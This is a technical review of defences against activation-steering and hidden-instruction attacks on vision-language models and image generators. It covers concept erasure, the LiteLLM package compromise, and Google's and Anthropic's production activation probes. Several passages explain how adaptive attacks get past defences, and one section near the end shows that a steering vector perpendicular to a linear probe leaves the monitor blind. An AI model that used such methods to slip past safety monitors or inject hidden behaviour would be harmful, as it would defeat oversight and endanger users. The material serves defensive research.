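Most of these methods add little running time. ASTRA and NullSteer added at most 2% to the time per token. SafeSteer raised the average time for an ordinary MM-Vet answer on LLaVA from 1.71 to 2.05 seconds, though answers to harmful requests became faster.

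### Attackers who know the defence

Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the model's weights, the harmful direction, the reference activation and the steering strength. The results differed greatly between models:

| Vision-language model | Undefended | ASTRA, unaware attacker | ASTRA, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 44.6–53.6% | 9.1–15.5% | 13.6–24.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 51.8–56.4% | 4.6–13.6% | 30.0–34.6% |
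| Qwen2-VL-7B | 67.3–76.4% | 5.0–18.2% | 58.2–69.1% |

The paper describes this as robust protection in most cases. That is fair for MiniGPT-4, but on Qwen2-VL the defence lowered the attacker's success by only 7 to 13 points. The defence worked better on Qwen2-VL when the attacker wanted toxic text. The average toxicity score was 51–56% on the undefended model and 9–25% on the defended model under the adaptive attack.

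One likely reason for the weakness is that ASTRA guards a single direction. An attacker who knows that direction can look for an image that changes the answer in the same way but moves the activations along others. Chen and colleagues found many such directions in text-only models, and vision-language models may have a similar number.

Zhu and colleagues report an adaptive test of NullSteer on MiniGPT-4, in which the attack success rate at one pixel limit fell from 49.1% to 19.3%. They report no such test on Qwen2-VL, where ASTRA nearly failed. Wu and colleagues' main experiments with SPO-VLM also don't include an adaptive attacker.

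An attacker may not need to know the defence in such detail. *STEERPROBE* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, September 2026) found that rewording requests and altering images raised the average rate of harmful answers under three steering defences, including NullSteer, from 7.43% to 18.36%.

### Instructions hidden in images, video or audio

An image can also carry an instruction to the model, such as to print a web address. The instruction is often harmless in itself, so steering the model away from harm would not stop it. *ARGUS* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) instead steers the model away from obeying the hidden instruction and towards obeying the user.

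The researchers recorded activations while a model processed answers to the user's instruction and answers to a hidden instruction. A linear probe distinguished the two with nearly 100% accuracy in most layers, and its weights give a steering direction. Several perpendicular directions also separated the two cases, so they searched for the combination that best preserved correct answers to the user.

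ARGUS works in three stages during a single run of the model. A probe in the early layers checks whether the input contains a hidden instruction. If so, ARGUS corrects the activations in the middle layers. A final probe in the late layers checks whether the model is still following the hidden instruction. If it is, ARGUS replaces the answer with a refusal.

The correction uses a fixed strength for the first word of the answer, then only as much as each later activation h needs:

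α = max(0, (w·h + b + τ)/‖w‖²)

h' = h − α·w

The probe's score is w·h + b, and a positive score means the model is following the hidden instruction. The formula lowers the score to −τ, a typical value for a model that is obeying its user. With w = (1, 0), b = 0 and τ = 1, an activation of (2, 5) has a score of 2, so the formula gives α = 3 and moves the activation to (−1, 5). An activation of (−4, 5) has a score of −4, which is already below −τ, so the formula leaves it unchanged.

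Lu and colleagues tested images and video on Qwen2-VL-7B and audio on Kimi-Audio-7B. The table shows how often the model correctly carried out each instruction.

| | Image | Video | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction, no defence | 25.1% | 28.2% | 12.6% |
| Hidden instruction, ARGUS | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| User's instruction under attack, no defence | 30.9% | 25.4% | 45.6% |
| User's instruction under attack, ARGUS | 46.3% | 37.8% | 58.0% |
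| User's instruction, no attack, with or without ARGUS | 49.6% | 37.6% | 65.7% |

ARGUS nearly eliminated the attack and restored most of the model's usefulness, while adding 3 to 6 milliseconds per input. The final check helped block the attack, since without it the model followed 4.3% of the instructions hidden in images.

The test was narrow, however. Every hidden instruction was to print ten random strings, and in the image test it appeared as a block of text beside the original picture. The attacker had no access to the model's weights. ARGUS would also need changes to work against a steering image. Its first stage looks for an instruction, which a steering image need not contain, so it might never switch the correction on.

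### Changing the picture before the model sees it

An operator can also try to destroy the attacker's pattern in the picture. Compression discards fine detail. Purification uses an image generator to reconstruct a clean version. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the picture, runs the model on each and combines the results. Alternatively, the operator can use a robust image encoder, which has had adversarial training so that small changes to the pixels have less effect on its output.

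Phute and Balakrishnan did not test any of these defences against their steering images. Results for ordinary adversarial images may not carry over, because smoothing and robust encoders mainly protect against small changes to a normal picture, and a steering image does not have to stay close to one. On the other hand, a single steering image has to work across many prompts through a precise pattern of activations, and processing the image might disturb that pattern enough to weaken the attack.

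Wang and colleagues tested two input-based defences against ordinary adversarial images. JailGuard alters the image several times and compares the model's answers, since an attack that depends on exact pixels should produce inconsistent ones. It cut attack success to 27–33% on MiniGPT-4 and 15–22% on Qwen2-VL, where it came fairly close to ASTRA, but it took about nine times as long because it needs nine answers per request. ECSO, which turns a suspicious image into a written description, cut success to 29–43% on MiniGPT-4 and 27–33% on Qwen2-VL, and took more than twice as long as the undefended model. ECSO might also stop a steering image, because the description contains none of the original pixels, but the model that writes the description is a weak point because it still has to process the image.

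Lu and colleagues tested two ways of cleaning inputs that contained hidden instructions. Adding random noise to images reduced how often the model followed the hidden instruction from 25.1% to 7.6%, and lowered its accuracy on clean images from 49.6% to 46.8%. With audio, noise stopped the attack completely but lowered accuracy on clean recordings from 65.7% to 41.0%. Asking an editing model to remove the instruction worked perfectly on images, with almost no loss of accuracy, but took about 13 seconds per image and nearly ten minutes per video. Editing worked because the instruction was readable text that the editor could find. A steering image may contain nothing comparable for an editor to remove.

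## Protecting image generators by erasing concepts and correcting activations

An injected direction can make an image generator produce nudity or violence when the prompt describes an ordinary scene. The main defences are to erase the concept from the generator or to correct its activations during generation. Some of these defences suppress nudity almost completely for ordinary prompts, but prompts designed to defeat one of the newest still succeeded 14 to 44% of the time. None of the studies reports testing these defences against a vector added inside the generator.

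### How much an injected direction changes the pictures

Briglia and colleagues hid their steering logic in the text encoders of three image generators. The trigger was again the Cyrillic "o", this time in the word "of". They generated pictures with and without the trigger from 10,481 captions in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. They then used InstructBLIP, a vision-language model, to classify whether each picture contained nudity or violence. The table shows how often it detected such content.

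| Image generator | Nudity, no trigger | Nudity, trigger | Violence, no trigger | Violence, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.3% | 19.3% | 0.1% | 27.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.6% | 46.9% | 0.0% | 52.4% |
| FLUX.1 | 0.8% | 90.5% | 0.0% | 91.4% |

InstructBLIP can misclassify pictures, but it flagged fewer than 1% of the clean ones, so ordinary mistakes can't explain the increases. NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts, provided a second measure of nudity. On a separate set of 463 prompts, the injection added about 1.1 detections of exposed breasts per FLUX picture.

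Briglia and colleagues suggest that more expressive text encoders may amplify the injected vector. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX both use a large language encoder called T5 alongside the smaller CLIP encoder, while Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses only CLIP. However, FLUX's 90.5% doesn't show that it is the easiest of the three to steer, because the attack on it used a strength setting of 8, compared with 1 for the other two. At strength 1, InstructBLIP found nudity in only 18.1% of FLUX's pictures for the 463 prompts, compared with 68.0% for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 71.9% for 3.5.

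### Unable to draw a concept, or only unable to reach it

An image generator can stop producing nudity because its denoiser has lost the ability to generate it, or because prompts no longer make the denoiser do so. The images may look the same in both cases, but an attack that injects a direction into the denoiser's activations would fail only if the ability is gone.

Suppose a text encoder turns each prompt into two numbers, and the denoiser draws nudity whenever the first number is above 2. A prompt that asks for nudity gives (3, 1). If a defender retrains the encoder so that this prompt gives (0, 1), the nudity disappears, but an attacker can bring it back by adding (3, 0) to the encoder's output. If the defender instead changes the denoiser so that no value of the first number produces nudity, the attacker can add any amount to that number without bringing the nudity back.

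A denoiser changed to erase a concept may still be able to draw it. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), an influential method from 2023, retrains the denoiser to avoid a named concept, but hostile prompts still recovered nudity in 73% of attempts. Researchers have also recovered erased concepts by supplying learned embeddings or images instead of words.

The most direct way to stop a generator from depicting a concept is to retrain the whole model without pictures of that concept. *ActErase* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) calls this expensive and unpredictable, warns that seemingly safe prompts may still produce the content, and cites Stable Diffusion 2 as an example of retraining on filtered data. Any benefit version 2.1 kept from that filtering was not enough, since the injection still produced nudity in about a fifth of its pictures of everyday scenes.

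### AdvUnlearn

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) combined concept erasure with adversarial training in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. Their method, AdvUnlearn, builds on ESD.

At each step, a denoiser predicts the noise in a half-finished picture. Let e(c) be the original denoiser's prediction for the concept c, and e(∅) its prediction with an empty prompt. ESD trains the new denoiser to answer the concept's name with

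e(∅) − η·(e(c) − e(∅))

where η sets the strength. If e(∅) = (1, 1), e(c) = (3, 1) and η = 1, the new target is (1, 1) − (2, 0) = (−1, 1). The concept used to move the prediction two units to the right, and it now moves the prediction two units to the left.

ESD trains only on the concept's name, so other wording can still work. AdvUnlearn searches for such wording during training:

min over θ of [ L_erase(θ, c*) + γ·L_keep(θ) ]

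c* = the altered prompt that minimises L_attack(θ, c′)

θ denotes the weights the defender trains. L_attack measures how far the protected generator's prediction for an altered prompt c′ is from the original generator's prediction for the concept, so a low value means c′ brings the concept back. After 30 search steps, the defender applies ESD's loss to the best prompt found, c*, and the cycle repeats. L_keep penalises changes to the predictions for 243 ordinary prompts, and γ sets the strength of this penalty.

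The researchers trained versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to erase nudity, then attacked each with UnlearnDiffAtk, a method that searches for hostile prompts. They measured picture quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. A lower FID is better.

| Training method | Part trained | Attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 16.7 |
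| ESD | Denoiser | 73.2% | 18.2 |
| ESD with adversarial training, no L_keep | Denoiser | 43.5% | 26.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | Denoiser | 64.8% | 19.9 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.5% | 59.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.1% | 19.3 |

In the denoiser, L_keep restored most of the lost quality but removed most of the added robustness. Training the text encoder gave a much better compromise. ESD alone made the encoder even harder to attack, but the poor FID suggests that it also damaged much of what the encoder needed for ordinary prompts.

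Applying AdvUnlearn to the text encoder also lowered the CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match their prompts, from 0.311 to 0.290. Training for 1,000 rounds took about 22 hours on one GPU. A version with a single search step took under three and a half hours, but attacks on it succeeded 28.9% of the time.

The gains were larger for other concepts. Attacks recovered Van Gogh's style in 2% of attempts, compared with 36% against ESD, and churches in 6%, compared with 60%.

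The protected encoder also worked in generators that Zhang and colleagues had not retrained. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, it cut attack success from 95.7% to 16.2%. In two more distantly related models, it cut success from 90.1% to 61.3% (DreamShaper) and from 83.1% to 43.0% (Protogen). Reusing the encoder is convenient for operators, but AdvUnlearn only made nudity harder to elicit with prompts. The denoisers in these tests were unchanged and could presumably still generate it.

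Results from another attack in the study support this reading. The attack replaces words with a learned vector placed among the token embeddings at the encoder's input. It recovered nudity from the AdvUnlearn generator in 39.4% of attempts, Van Gogh's style in 28%, and four kinds of object in 24 to 48%. This is the study's closest test to an injected direction, but the vector still has to pass through every layer of the protected encoder, while a vector added in a late layer would skip most of them.

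### Redirecting activations with ActErase

ActErase requires no training. The defender runs the generator on pairs of prompts, one containing the concept and one unrelated to it, and records the activations inside the denoiser's feed-forward layers. A mask M marks the places where the concept prompt produces the stronger response. When the generator runs, ActErase replaces the marked activations with stored averages:

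x′ = M·x_stored + (1 − M)·x

Each entry of the mask M is 1 or 0, and the multiplication is entry by entry. For example, if the mask covers only the first of two numbers and the stored value there is 1, an activation of (5, 2) becomes (1, 2).

Sun and colleagues tested ActErase on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 4,703 prompts from I2P, a set of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. They compared it with two adversarial or robust erasure methods from 2025. STEREO first searches for embeddings that bring the concept back, then trains the generator against them. TRCE also trains in two stages and is designed to catch prompts that imply the concept without naming it. The attack column averages results over seven prompt sets, most of them hostile.

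| Method | Exposed body parts detected | Average attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 665 | – | 17.0 |
| STEREO | 9 | 1.3% | 26.0 |
| TRCE | 18 | 1.3% | 17.2 |
| ActErase | 6 | 0.6% | 16.7 |

STEREO's robustness came with a large loss of picture quality. After it erased an object such as a church or a French horn, a classifier recognised the other objects only 39 to 60% of the time. TRCE preserved them much better, at 92 to 97%, but after it erased churches, the generator still drew recognisable ones 71.5% of the time. ActErase fell between the two in preserving other objects, at 78 to 85%, and cut recognition of the erased objects to 0.2 to 4.2%.

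The hostile prompts in this study were probably weaker than those in the others. UnlearnDiffAtk recovered nudity from ESD in 27% of attempts, compared with 73% in the AdvUnlearn study and 83% in a later one. Reusing prompts prepared for a different generator would give this kind of result. ActErase's 0.6% is therefore weak evidence that it can resist an attacker who searches for prompts against it specifically.

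ActErase's picture quality is sensitive to its mask threshold, which the paper sets at 0.01. Raising the threshold to 0.02 cut the share of pictures with nudity from 1.9% to 0.7%, but increased the FID (lower is better) from 16.7 to 36.7. Removing the mask eliminated nudity but increased the FID to 84.6. A defender who replaced more activations to gain a safety margin would badly damage ordinary pictures.

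The method also worked on two newer generators, again with nudity prompts and no injected vectors. The share of pictures with nudity fell from 7.0% to 0.4% on Stable Diffusion XL and from 7.1% to 0.3% on Stable Diffusion 3.

### Protecting other concepts with RASteer

Concepts overlap, so subtracting one concept's direction from the activations can damage other content that the operator wants to keep. *RASteer* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in CASteer, an earlier method that corrects each image patch whose activation points towards the unwanted concept. When CASteer erased the cartoon character Sonic, it also turned Snoopy into an ordinary dog. At its default threshold, CASteer corrected 65% of activations from concepts that should have been kept and missed 21% of activations from the unwanted concept.

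RASteer starts with the unwanted concept's direction f and a set of directions for concepts to keep. It removes part of the overlap from f and rescales the result to length 1, which gives a new direction d. It then corrects the activation c in the denoiser's cross-attention layers, where text influences the picture:

c′ = c − β·max(d·c, 0)·d

The strength β is 2 by default on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

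Suppose f = (0.6, 0.8) and the only concept to keep lies along (1, 0). An activation of (5, 0) belongs entirely to that concept, and subtracting along f would seriously damage it by changing it to (1.4, −4.8). If RASteer removed all of f's overlap with the concept, d would be (0, 1), and subtracting along d would leave the activation at (5, 0).

Removing the whole overlap can also leave the unwanted concept recognisable, because some of its identifying features may lie along the shared directions. RASteer therefore removes only part of the overlap. It measures the overlap o as the squared length of f's shared part, then removes a fraction 1 − o of that part. Here o is 0.36, so RASteer removes 64% of the shared component of 0.6, leaving (0.216, 0.8). After rescaling, d is about (0.26, 0.97), and the kept activation becomes (4.3, −2.5).

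In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, RASteer cut the number of exposed body parts detected on I2P prompts from 612 to 13, compared with 24 for CASteer. It also changed ordinary COCO pictures less, scoring 0.304 to CASteer's 0.351 on LPIPS, which measures visible difference from the original generator's pictures.

The difference was clearer for cartoon characters. After RASteer erased Snoopy, a classifier still recognised him in 10.8% of pictures, compared with 35.0% after CASteer. It recognised Mickey Mouse 99.6% of the time with RASteer and 94.6% with CASteer.

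A stronger correction did not always make the generator safer. Detections on I2P fell to 4 at β = 3, then rose to 16 at β = 4. At β = 2, the correction already reverses the component along d, so a component of 3 becomes −3. Larger values of β push the activation further to the opposite side, where the denoiser may behave unpredictably.

The experiments cover only the Stable Diffusion family and include no prompts written to defeat RASteer, although many I2P prompts are harder than plain requests because they lead to unsafe pictures without naming the content. To protect other concepts, RASteer corrects less along directions they share with the unwanted concept. An attacker might exploit this by pushing activations along those directions.

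### Dynamic Semantic Steering

Dynamic Semantic Steering (DSS; Gong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate to determine whether a picture needs correction. It also moves the activations toward a chosen target instead of only pushing them away from the unwanted concept.

To prepare its correction, DSS has a language model write 256 descriptions of the unwanted concept. It finds the region of the text encoder's space where these descriptions cluster most densely and moves outward until the density stops changing much. It then picks harmless captions near that point, so that the correction changes as little else as possible. For nudity, these captions might describe people in similar scenes.

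The gate reads a cross-attention layer in the middle of the denoiser. It compares the current activation with the average activation for the 256 descriptions and with the average for the harmless captions:

score = cos_unwanted / (cos_unwanted + cos_harmless)

The two terms are cosine similarities, with negative values set to 0. Similarities of 0.6 and 0.3 give a score of about 0.67. The threshold is halfway between the highest score among the harmless captions and the lowest score among the descriptions. The generator runs normally when the score is below the threshold.

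Above the threshold, DSS moves the activation f along the line from the unwanted average S to a harmless reference B:

f′ = f + a·(B − S)

a = (f − B)·(S − B) / ((1 + λ)·‖S − B‖²)

B is a weighted average of the harmless captions' activations, with more weight on those that resemble the current picture. A higher λ preserves more of the original activation. With S = (4, 0), B = (0, 0) and λ = 0.25, an activation of (4, 2) gives a = 16/20 = 0.8 and moves to (0.8, 2). The correction removes 80% of the distance from B along the first axis and leaves the second coordinate unchanged.

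DSS applies this rule to the text encoder's output and to the cross-attention activations, at four steps spread across the generation process. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it cut the share of pictures with sexual content from 69.4% to 0%, with weapons from 92.0% to 19.0%, and with violence from 85.0% to 35.5%. On FLUX, nudity fell from 64.4% to 7.2%. These figures come from non-adversarial prompts. Each picture took about 2.4 seconds, compared with 1.9 for generators with edited weights.

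#### Attacks designed around the gate and the correction

Gong and colleagues then tested DSS against attackers who knew how it worked. The attackers could optimise a prompt's wording or embeddings, but could not alter activations inside the generator. DSS could fail if the gate missed the concept, or if the gate detected it but the correction did not remove it. The researchers built one attack against the gate, one against the correction and one against both. The attack on the correction tries to put the evidence of the unwanted concept at right angles to the line from S to B, where the correction has no effect, as with the second axis in the example.

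| Attack target | Concept | Without DSS | With DSS | Missed by the gate | Correction failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | Sexual content | 93.5% | 17.5% | 10.0% | 7.5% |
| Gate | Weapons | 96.5% | 30.0% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| Gate | Van Gogh's style | 98.5% | 13.5% | 12.0% | 1.5% |
| Correction | Sexual content | 96.0% | 25.5% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| Correction | Weapons | 98.0% | 43.5% | 3.5% | 40.0% |
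| Correction | Van Gogh's style | 99.0% | 18.0% | 2.0% | 16.0% |
| Both | Sexual content | 95.0% | 23.0% | 7.0% | 16.0% |
| Both | Weapons | 97.5% | 38.5% | 12.5% | 26.0% |
| Both | Van Gogh's style | 100% | 25.5% | 11.0% | 14.5% |

The correction was weaker than the gate. When the attack targeted the correction, the gate detected all but 2 to 3.5% of attempts, but the correction left recognisable weapons in 40% of the pictures. A defender could instead refuse to produce a picture whenever the gate responds, so that in these attacks only the undetected attempts would succeed. This would also block any harmless prompts that trigger the gate, and the paper does not give the rate at which that happens.

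These figures probably understate what a determined attacker could do. UnlearnDiffAtk, which searched for prompts against DSS without using its gate or correction direction, succeeded 19.5% of the time for nudity and 39.0% for weapons. The attack designed to bypass the gate did worse, at 17.5% and 30.0%. The attack on both the gate and the correction did worse than the attack on the correction alone for two of the three concepts. Attackers with more information should do at least as well if they search thoroughly enough, so the searches probably stopped too early.

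The success of the attack on the correction depended heavily on the choice of harmless reference. It averaged 83.2% with one fixed reference for every prompt, compared with 29.0% for DSS, which matches references to each prompt. The fixed reference left about 90% of the evidence for the concept outside the line of correction. With matched references, about 56% remained outside it, and 79% for weapons, so DSS still leaves an attacker much to exploit.

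Gong and colleagues also tested DSS by replacing its harmless references with unrelated ones or adding random noise to them. Even the most extreme settings raised the share of unwanted pictures only from 0% to 5.6% and 7.7%. These results suggest that DSS tolerates accidental faults, but an attacker with the same access would choose the changes deliberately and could do much more damage.

### Filters on the finished picture

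A filter can check the picture before anyone sees it. The check applies whether the content came from a prompt, an injected vector or altered weights, as long as it is visible.

The InstructBLIP and NudeNet results are the only direct evidence here of how detectors perform on pictures from a generator with an injected direction. Briglia and colleagues used both to score the attack, but an operator could use them as filters. InstructBLIP flagged 90.5% of the triggered FLUX pictures for nudity. Nobody labelled the pictures independently, so we don't know how many unsafe ones it missed. To measure that, people would need to check a sample of the pictures.

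InstructBLIP flagged 0.3 to 0.8% of the clean pictures, which gives a rough idea of its false alarm rate. At that rate, a million clean requests would produce 3,000 to 8,000 alerts, though some of the flagged pictures may really have contained nudity. A false alarm is also a fairly minor problem for an image service, which can often generate another picture instead of refusing the request.

Filters catch only the content they are built to detect. In Gong and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image safety checker cut the share of sexual pictures from 69.4% to 7.8%, but violent pictures stayed at 85.0% and weapons at 92.0%. Violent pictures produced with a steering vector would presumably pass this checker as easily as those produced with ordinary prompts. The operator would need a filter for each kind of content, just as counter-steering needs a direction for each.

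Filters have a poor reputation in research on concept erasure. Gong and colleagues call them practical where users can reach the generator only through a web service, but easier to bypass for someone with deeper access. A user who runs the generator on their own computer can switch the filter off. This matters less when the user is the victim of an injected direction and wants the filter to work. The victim needs to get the filter from a different source, because an attacker who alters the generator's code could also disable a filter in the same package. Customers of a web service can run their own filter on the pictures they receive, but they cannot apply any of the activation corrections.

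### Which defences would still act on an injected direction

The effect of an injected vector depends on whether the defence acts before or after the point of injection. Briglia and colleagues injected their vector in a late layer of the text encoder. The table shows where each defence acts relative to that layer. The last column gives predictions based on the defences' designs, because the studies described here did not test any of them against this attack.

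| Defence | Where it acts | What it has faced | Likely effect on a vector added late in the text encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder's weights | Hostile prompts and learned embeddings | Little, because most of the protected layers come earlier |
| ActErase | Denoiser's feed-forward layers | Hostile prompts | Overwrites the marked activations but no others |
| RASteer | Denoiser's cross-attention layers | Ordinary and suggestive prompts | Reduces or reverses the part along its direction |
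| DSS | Text encoder's output and denoiser's cross-attention layers | Hostile prompts and embeddings, some designed against DSS | Could detect the shift and remove part of it |
| Image safety checker | Finished picture | Ordinary prompts | Catches visible content of the kinds it covers |

AdvUnlearn is especially exposed to injected vectors when it erases objects and styles. Zhang and colleagues found that training only the first layer of the text encoder protected these concepts well enough against hostile prompts. In that version, a vector added after the first layer would pass only through weights that training had not changed.

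ActErase overwrites activations instead of subtracting from them, so it can undo a change of any size to the activations its mask covers. In the earlier example, if an attack raises (5, 2) to (50, 2), ActErase still resets the activations to (1, 2). But if the attack raises the second number, which the mask does not cover, ActErase does not correct the change. Sun and colleagues chose the mask by comparing prompts, and an injected vector may change activations outside it.

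Some indirect evidence suggests that DSS's gate would detect an injection. Gong and colleagues collected cases where the prompt and the picture differed in safety. The gate's score separated safe prompts that produced unsafe pictures from unsafe prompts that produced safe ones with an AUC of 0.997, while scores based on the text alone overlapped heavily. An injected direction also produces unsafe pictures from safe prompts. However, the test used no injected vectors, and its cases were selected to show a contrast.

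Detecting the injection may not be enough, because a partial correction can leave too much of it in place. On the 463 prompts mentioned earlier, reducing the strength of the FLUX attack from 8 to 4 lowered detected nudity only from 95.7% to 93.5%. At strength 2 it was still 65.4%, and at strength 1 it was 18.1%, compared with 7.8% without the attack. A correction that removed 80% of the push, as in the DSS example, would leave a strength of 1.6. This is a rough guide, since DSS also corrects the denoiser and might remove more there.

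An operator could measure these effects by running the same triggered prompts through a generator with each defence switched on, using random vectors as a control. They would also need to check image quality, because a defence that turned every attacked image into noise would get a perfect score on a nudity test.

Defences in the denoiser make most sense when the operator trusts the denoiser's code but gets the text encoder from another source. If the attacker also controls the denoiser's code, the operator can't rely on any correction inside it, but could still check the generated image with a separate filter.

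## What is known from deployed services

The experiments described here show that injected directions change the behaviour of models that researchers downloaded and ran themselves. They do not show that such an attack works through a public service, or that anyone has used one against real users. Relevant evidence from real deployments includes attackers' tampering with widely used AI software, and the results Google and Anthropic have published for activation probes built to monitor their own services.

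### From a downloaded model to real users

Briglia and colleagues stored their altered LLaVA in a private repository and never released it. Their results are good evidence that hidden steering logic works once a victim loads it, but weaker evidence that it would reach a real product, because a company might run the weights with its own code or reject the package.

Users of a public service could be exposed in two ways. The host could unknowingly run a tampered model, which should behave as it did in the experiments if the trigger reaches it unchanged. Or a customer could send a steering image to an untampered service. This is harder because Phute and Balakrishnan needed full access to a copy of the model to make their images, and a service may resize or compress uploaded images. None of the experiments described here tested either attack on a working public service.

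The laboratory studies don't document an injected direction used against real users. They didn't investigate incidents, so they can't show that it has never happened. Victims might have little to report, since a polite refusal or a recommendation for one car brand looks like an ordinary answer.

### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets software use models from many providers through one interface. On 24 March 2026, an attacker published two altered versions on the Python Package Index (PyPI). According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), both versions had malicious code in a file in its gateway, which passes requests to models. The second also contained a file that Python runs whenever it starts. The code collected passwords, access keys and cloud credentials and sent them to an outside server.

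*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner in LiteLLM's build system. The build system did not pin Trivy to a specific version, and it ran a compromised one. All the build steps shared one environment, so the scanner could read the credentials for publishing LiteLLM. The attacker apparently used them to upload the altered packages directly to PyPI, leaving the public source code untouched.

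FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how a bug exposed the malware. A code editor add-on had automatically installed LiteLLM on one of the company's machines. The malware's startup file launched another Python process, which ran the same file and launched another, until the machine crashed.

LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with over 119,000 downloads. PyPI's time fits the download count better, because 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes would be almost 3,000 a minute, while LiteLLM normally averages about 1,700. There were probably fewer victims than downloads, since automated systems often install the same package repeatedly.

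The LiteLLM incident shows that an attacker can tamper with trusted AI software and distribute it widely within hours, but not that anyone injected a steering vector. LiteLLM and FutureSearch describe code that stole credentials and tried to keep its access to infected systems, and neither mentions changes to a model's activations. Briglia and colleagues cite the incident only as an analogy. Even so, code with that much access could probably have altered a model running on the same machine.

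Some of the precautions that worked here would also help against steering logic. LiteLLM's official Docker image, which bundles the software with its dependencies, was unaffected because it used fixed versions. PyPI recommends lock files, which record each package's version number and hash, so that a changed package fails to install.

PyPI also recommends waiting a few days before installing new releases. A three-day wait would have prevented the LiteLLM attack, but waiting only helps if someone else finds the problem first. Dormant steering logic doesn't have to crash a machine or contact an outside server, so it could easily go unnoticed for much longer. Comparing the package with a trusted original would be more useful. FutureSearch noticed that the altered version had no matching release in LiteLLM's public source code, and LiteLLM later checked its older packages against that code.

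### Activation probes in production

Google developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested them on Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* and report that the findings informed probes now running in user-facing versions of Gemini.

A simple probe scores the activation at each token and averages the scores. This fails on long inputs, where harmless text can outweigh a short harmful request. Suppose 990 tokens score −1 and 10 consecutive tokens score 5. The average is

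(990 × (−1) + 10 × 5) / 1,000 = −0.94

With a threshold of 0, the probe would miss the request. The researchers' preferred probe instead averages over every run of ten tokens and takes the highest result, which is 5 in this example. (The real probe also learns to give some tokens more weight than others.)

The table compares the two probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the same inputs. The first four rows give false-positive rates, and the rest give the share of attacks missed.

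| Input | Simple average | Preferred probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: short coding requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless: short cybersecurity requests | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless: long coding requests | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless: cybersecurity conversations | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Attack: short requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack: long requests | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
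| Attack: conversations that turn harmful | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attack: known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attack: requests rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The new design nearly solved the problem with long inputs, although the researchers trained it only on short ones. It still missed a quarter of the conversations that turned harmful and two-fifths of the requests rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. The error rates come from prepared test sets, so they do not show how often the deployed probes are wrong on live traffic.

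The main advantage of a probe is its low cost. It reuses activations the model has already computed, which made it over 10,000 times cheaper than using Gemini as a classifier. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash only for the 8% of inputs the probe was unsure about gave a lower overall error than either method alone, though the difference was small compared with the uncertainty in the measurements.

Anthropic's system also combines a probe with a larger classifier, but its purpose is to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a linear probe that reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations during each exchange. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

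z = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

For example, a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 give a combined score of 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25. If the final threshold were 0, the system would allow the exchange even though the probe's score alone indicated suspicion.

The researchers ran this system on real traffic for a month in a shadow deployment, which records a system's decisions without enforcing them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier for a second check, and the full system flagged 0.05%. False positives therefore made up at most 0.05% of all traffic, but the trial does not show how many harmful exchanges the system missed.

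The researchers tested this by paying people to attack the system. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, the attackers found one serious weakness. No attack got the system to answer all eight target questions in at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. This is stronger evidence than results from a fixed test set because the attackers could change their approach after a failure. In 2025, after earlier tests of monitors that use little compute, Anthropic had warned that such results need adaptive testing before anyone accepts them.

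The system needed 3.5% as much computing as Anthropic's previous classifiers, and Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude.

### Why these probes may miss an injected direction

Google and Anthropic train their probes to detect harmful requests and answers, but a direction-injection attack may involve neither. For example, if an injected vector makes a model recommend one brand or refuse a harmless question, the prompt and answer contain nothing the probes were trained to detect.

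The arithmetic shows how a linear probe could miss the vector itself. The probe scores an activation h as w·h + b, where w and b are learned. Adding a steering vector v at strength a, at the layer the probe reads, changes the score to

w·(h + a·v) + b = (w·h + b) + a·(w·v)

If v is perpendicular to w, then w·v = 0 and the score stays the same, however large a is. For example, with w = (1, 0), a push along (0, 5) has no effect on the score. If v points partly against w, the injection lowers the score and could hide a harmful request from the probe.

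Google's probes read one layer near the middle of the model, so they cannot detect a vector added at a later layer. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes reading every layer worked best against jailbreaks. Such a probe would receive the altered activations, but it would still have to learn which changes are suspicious.

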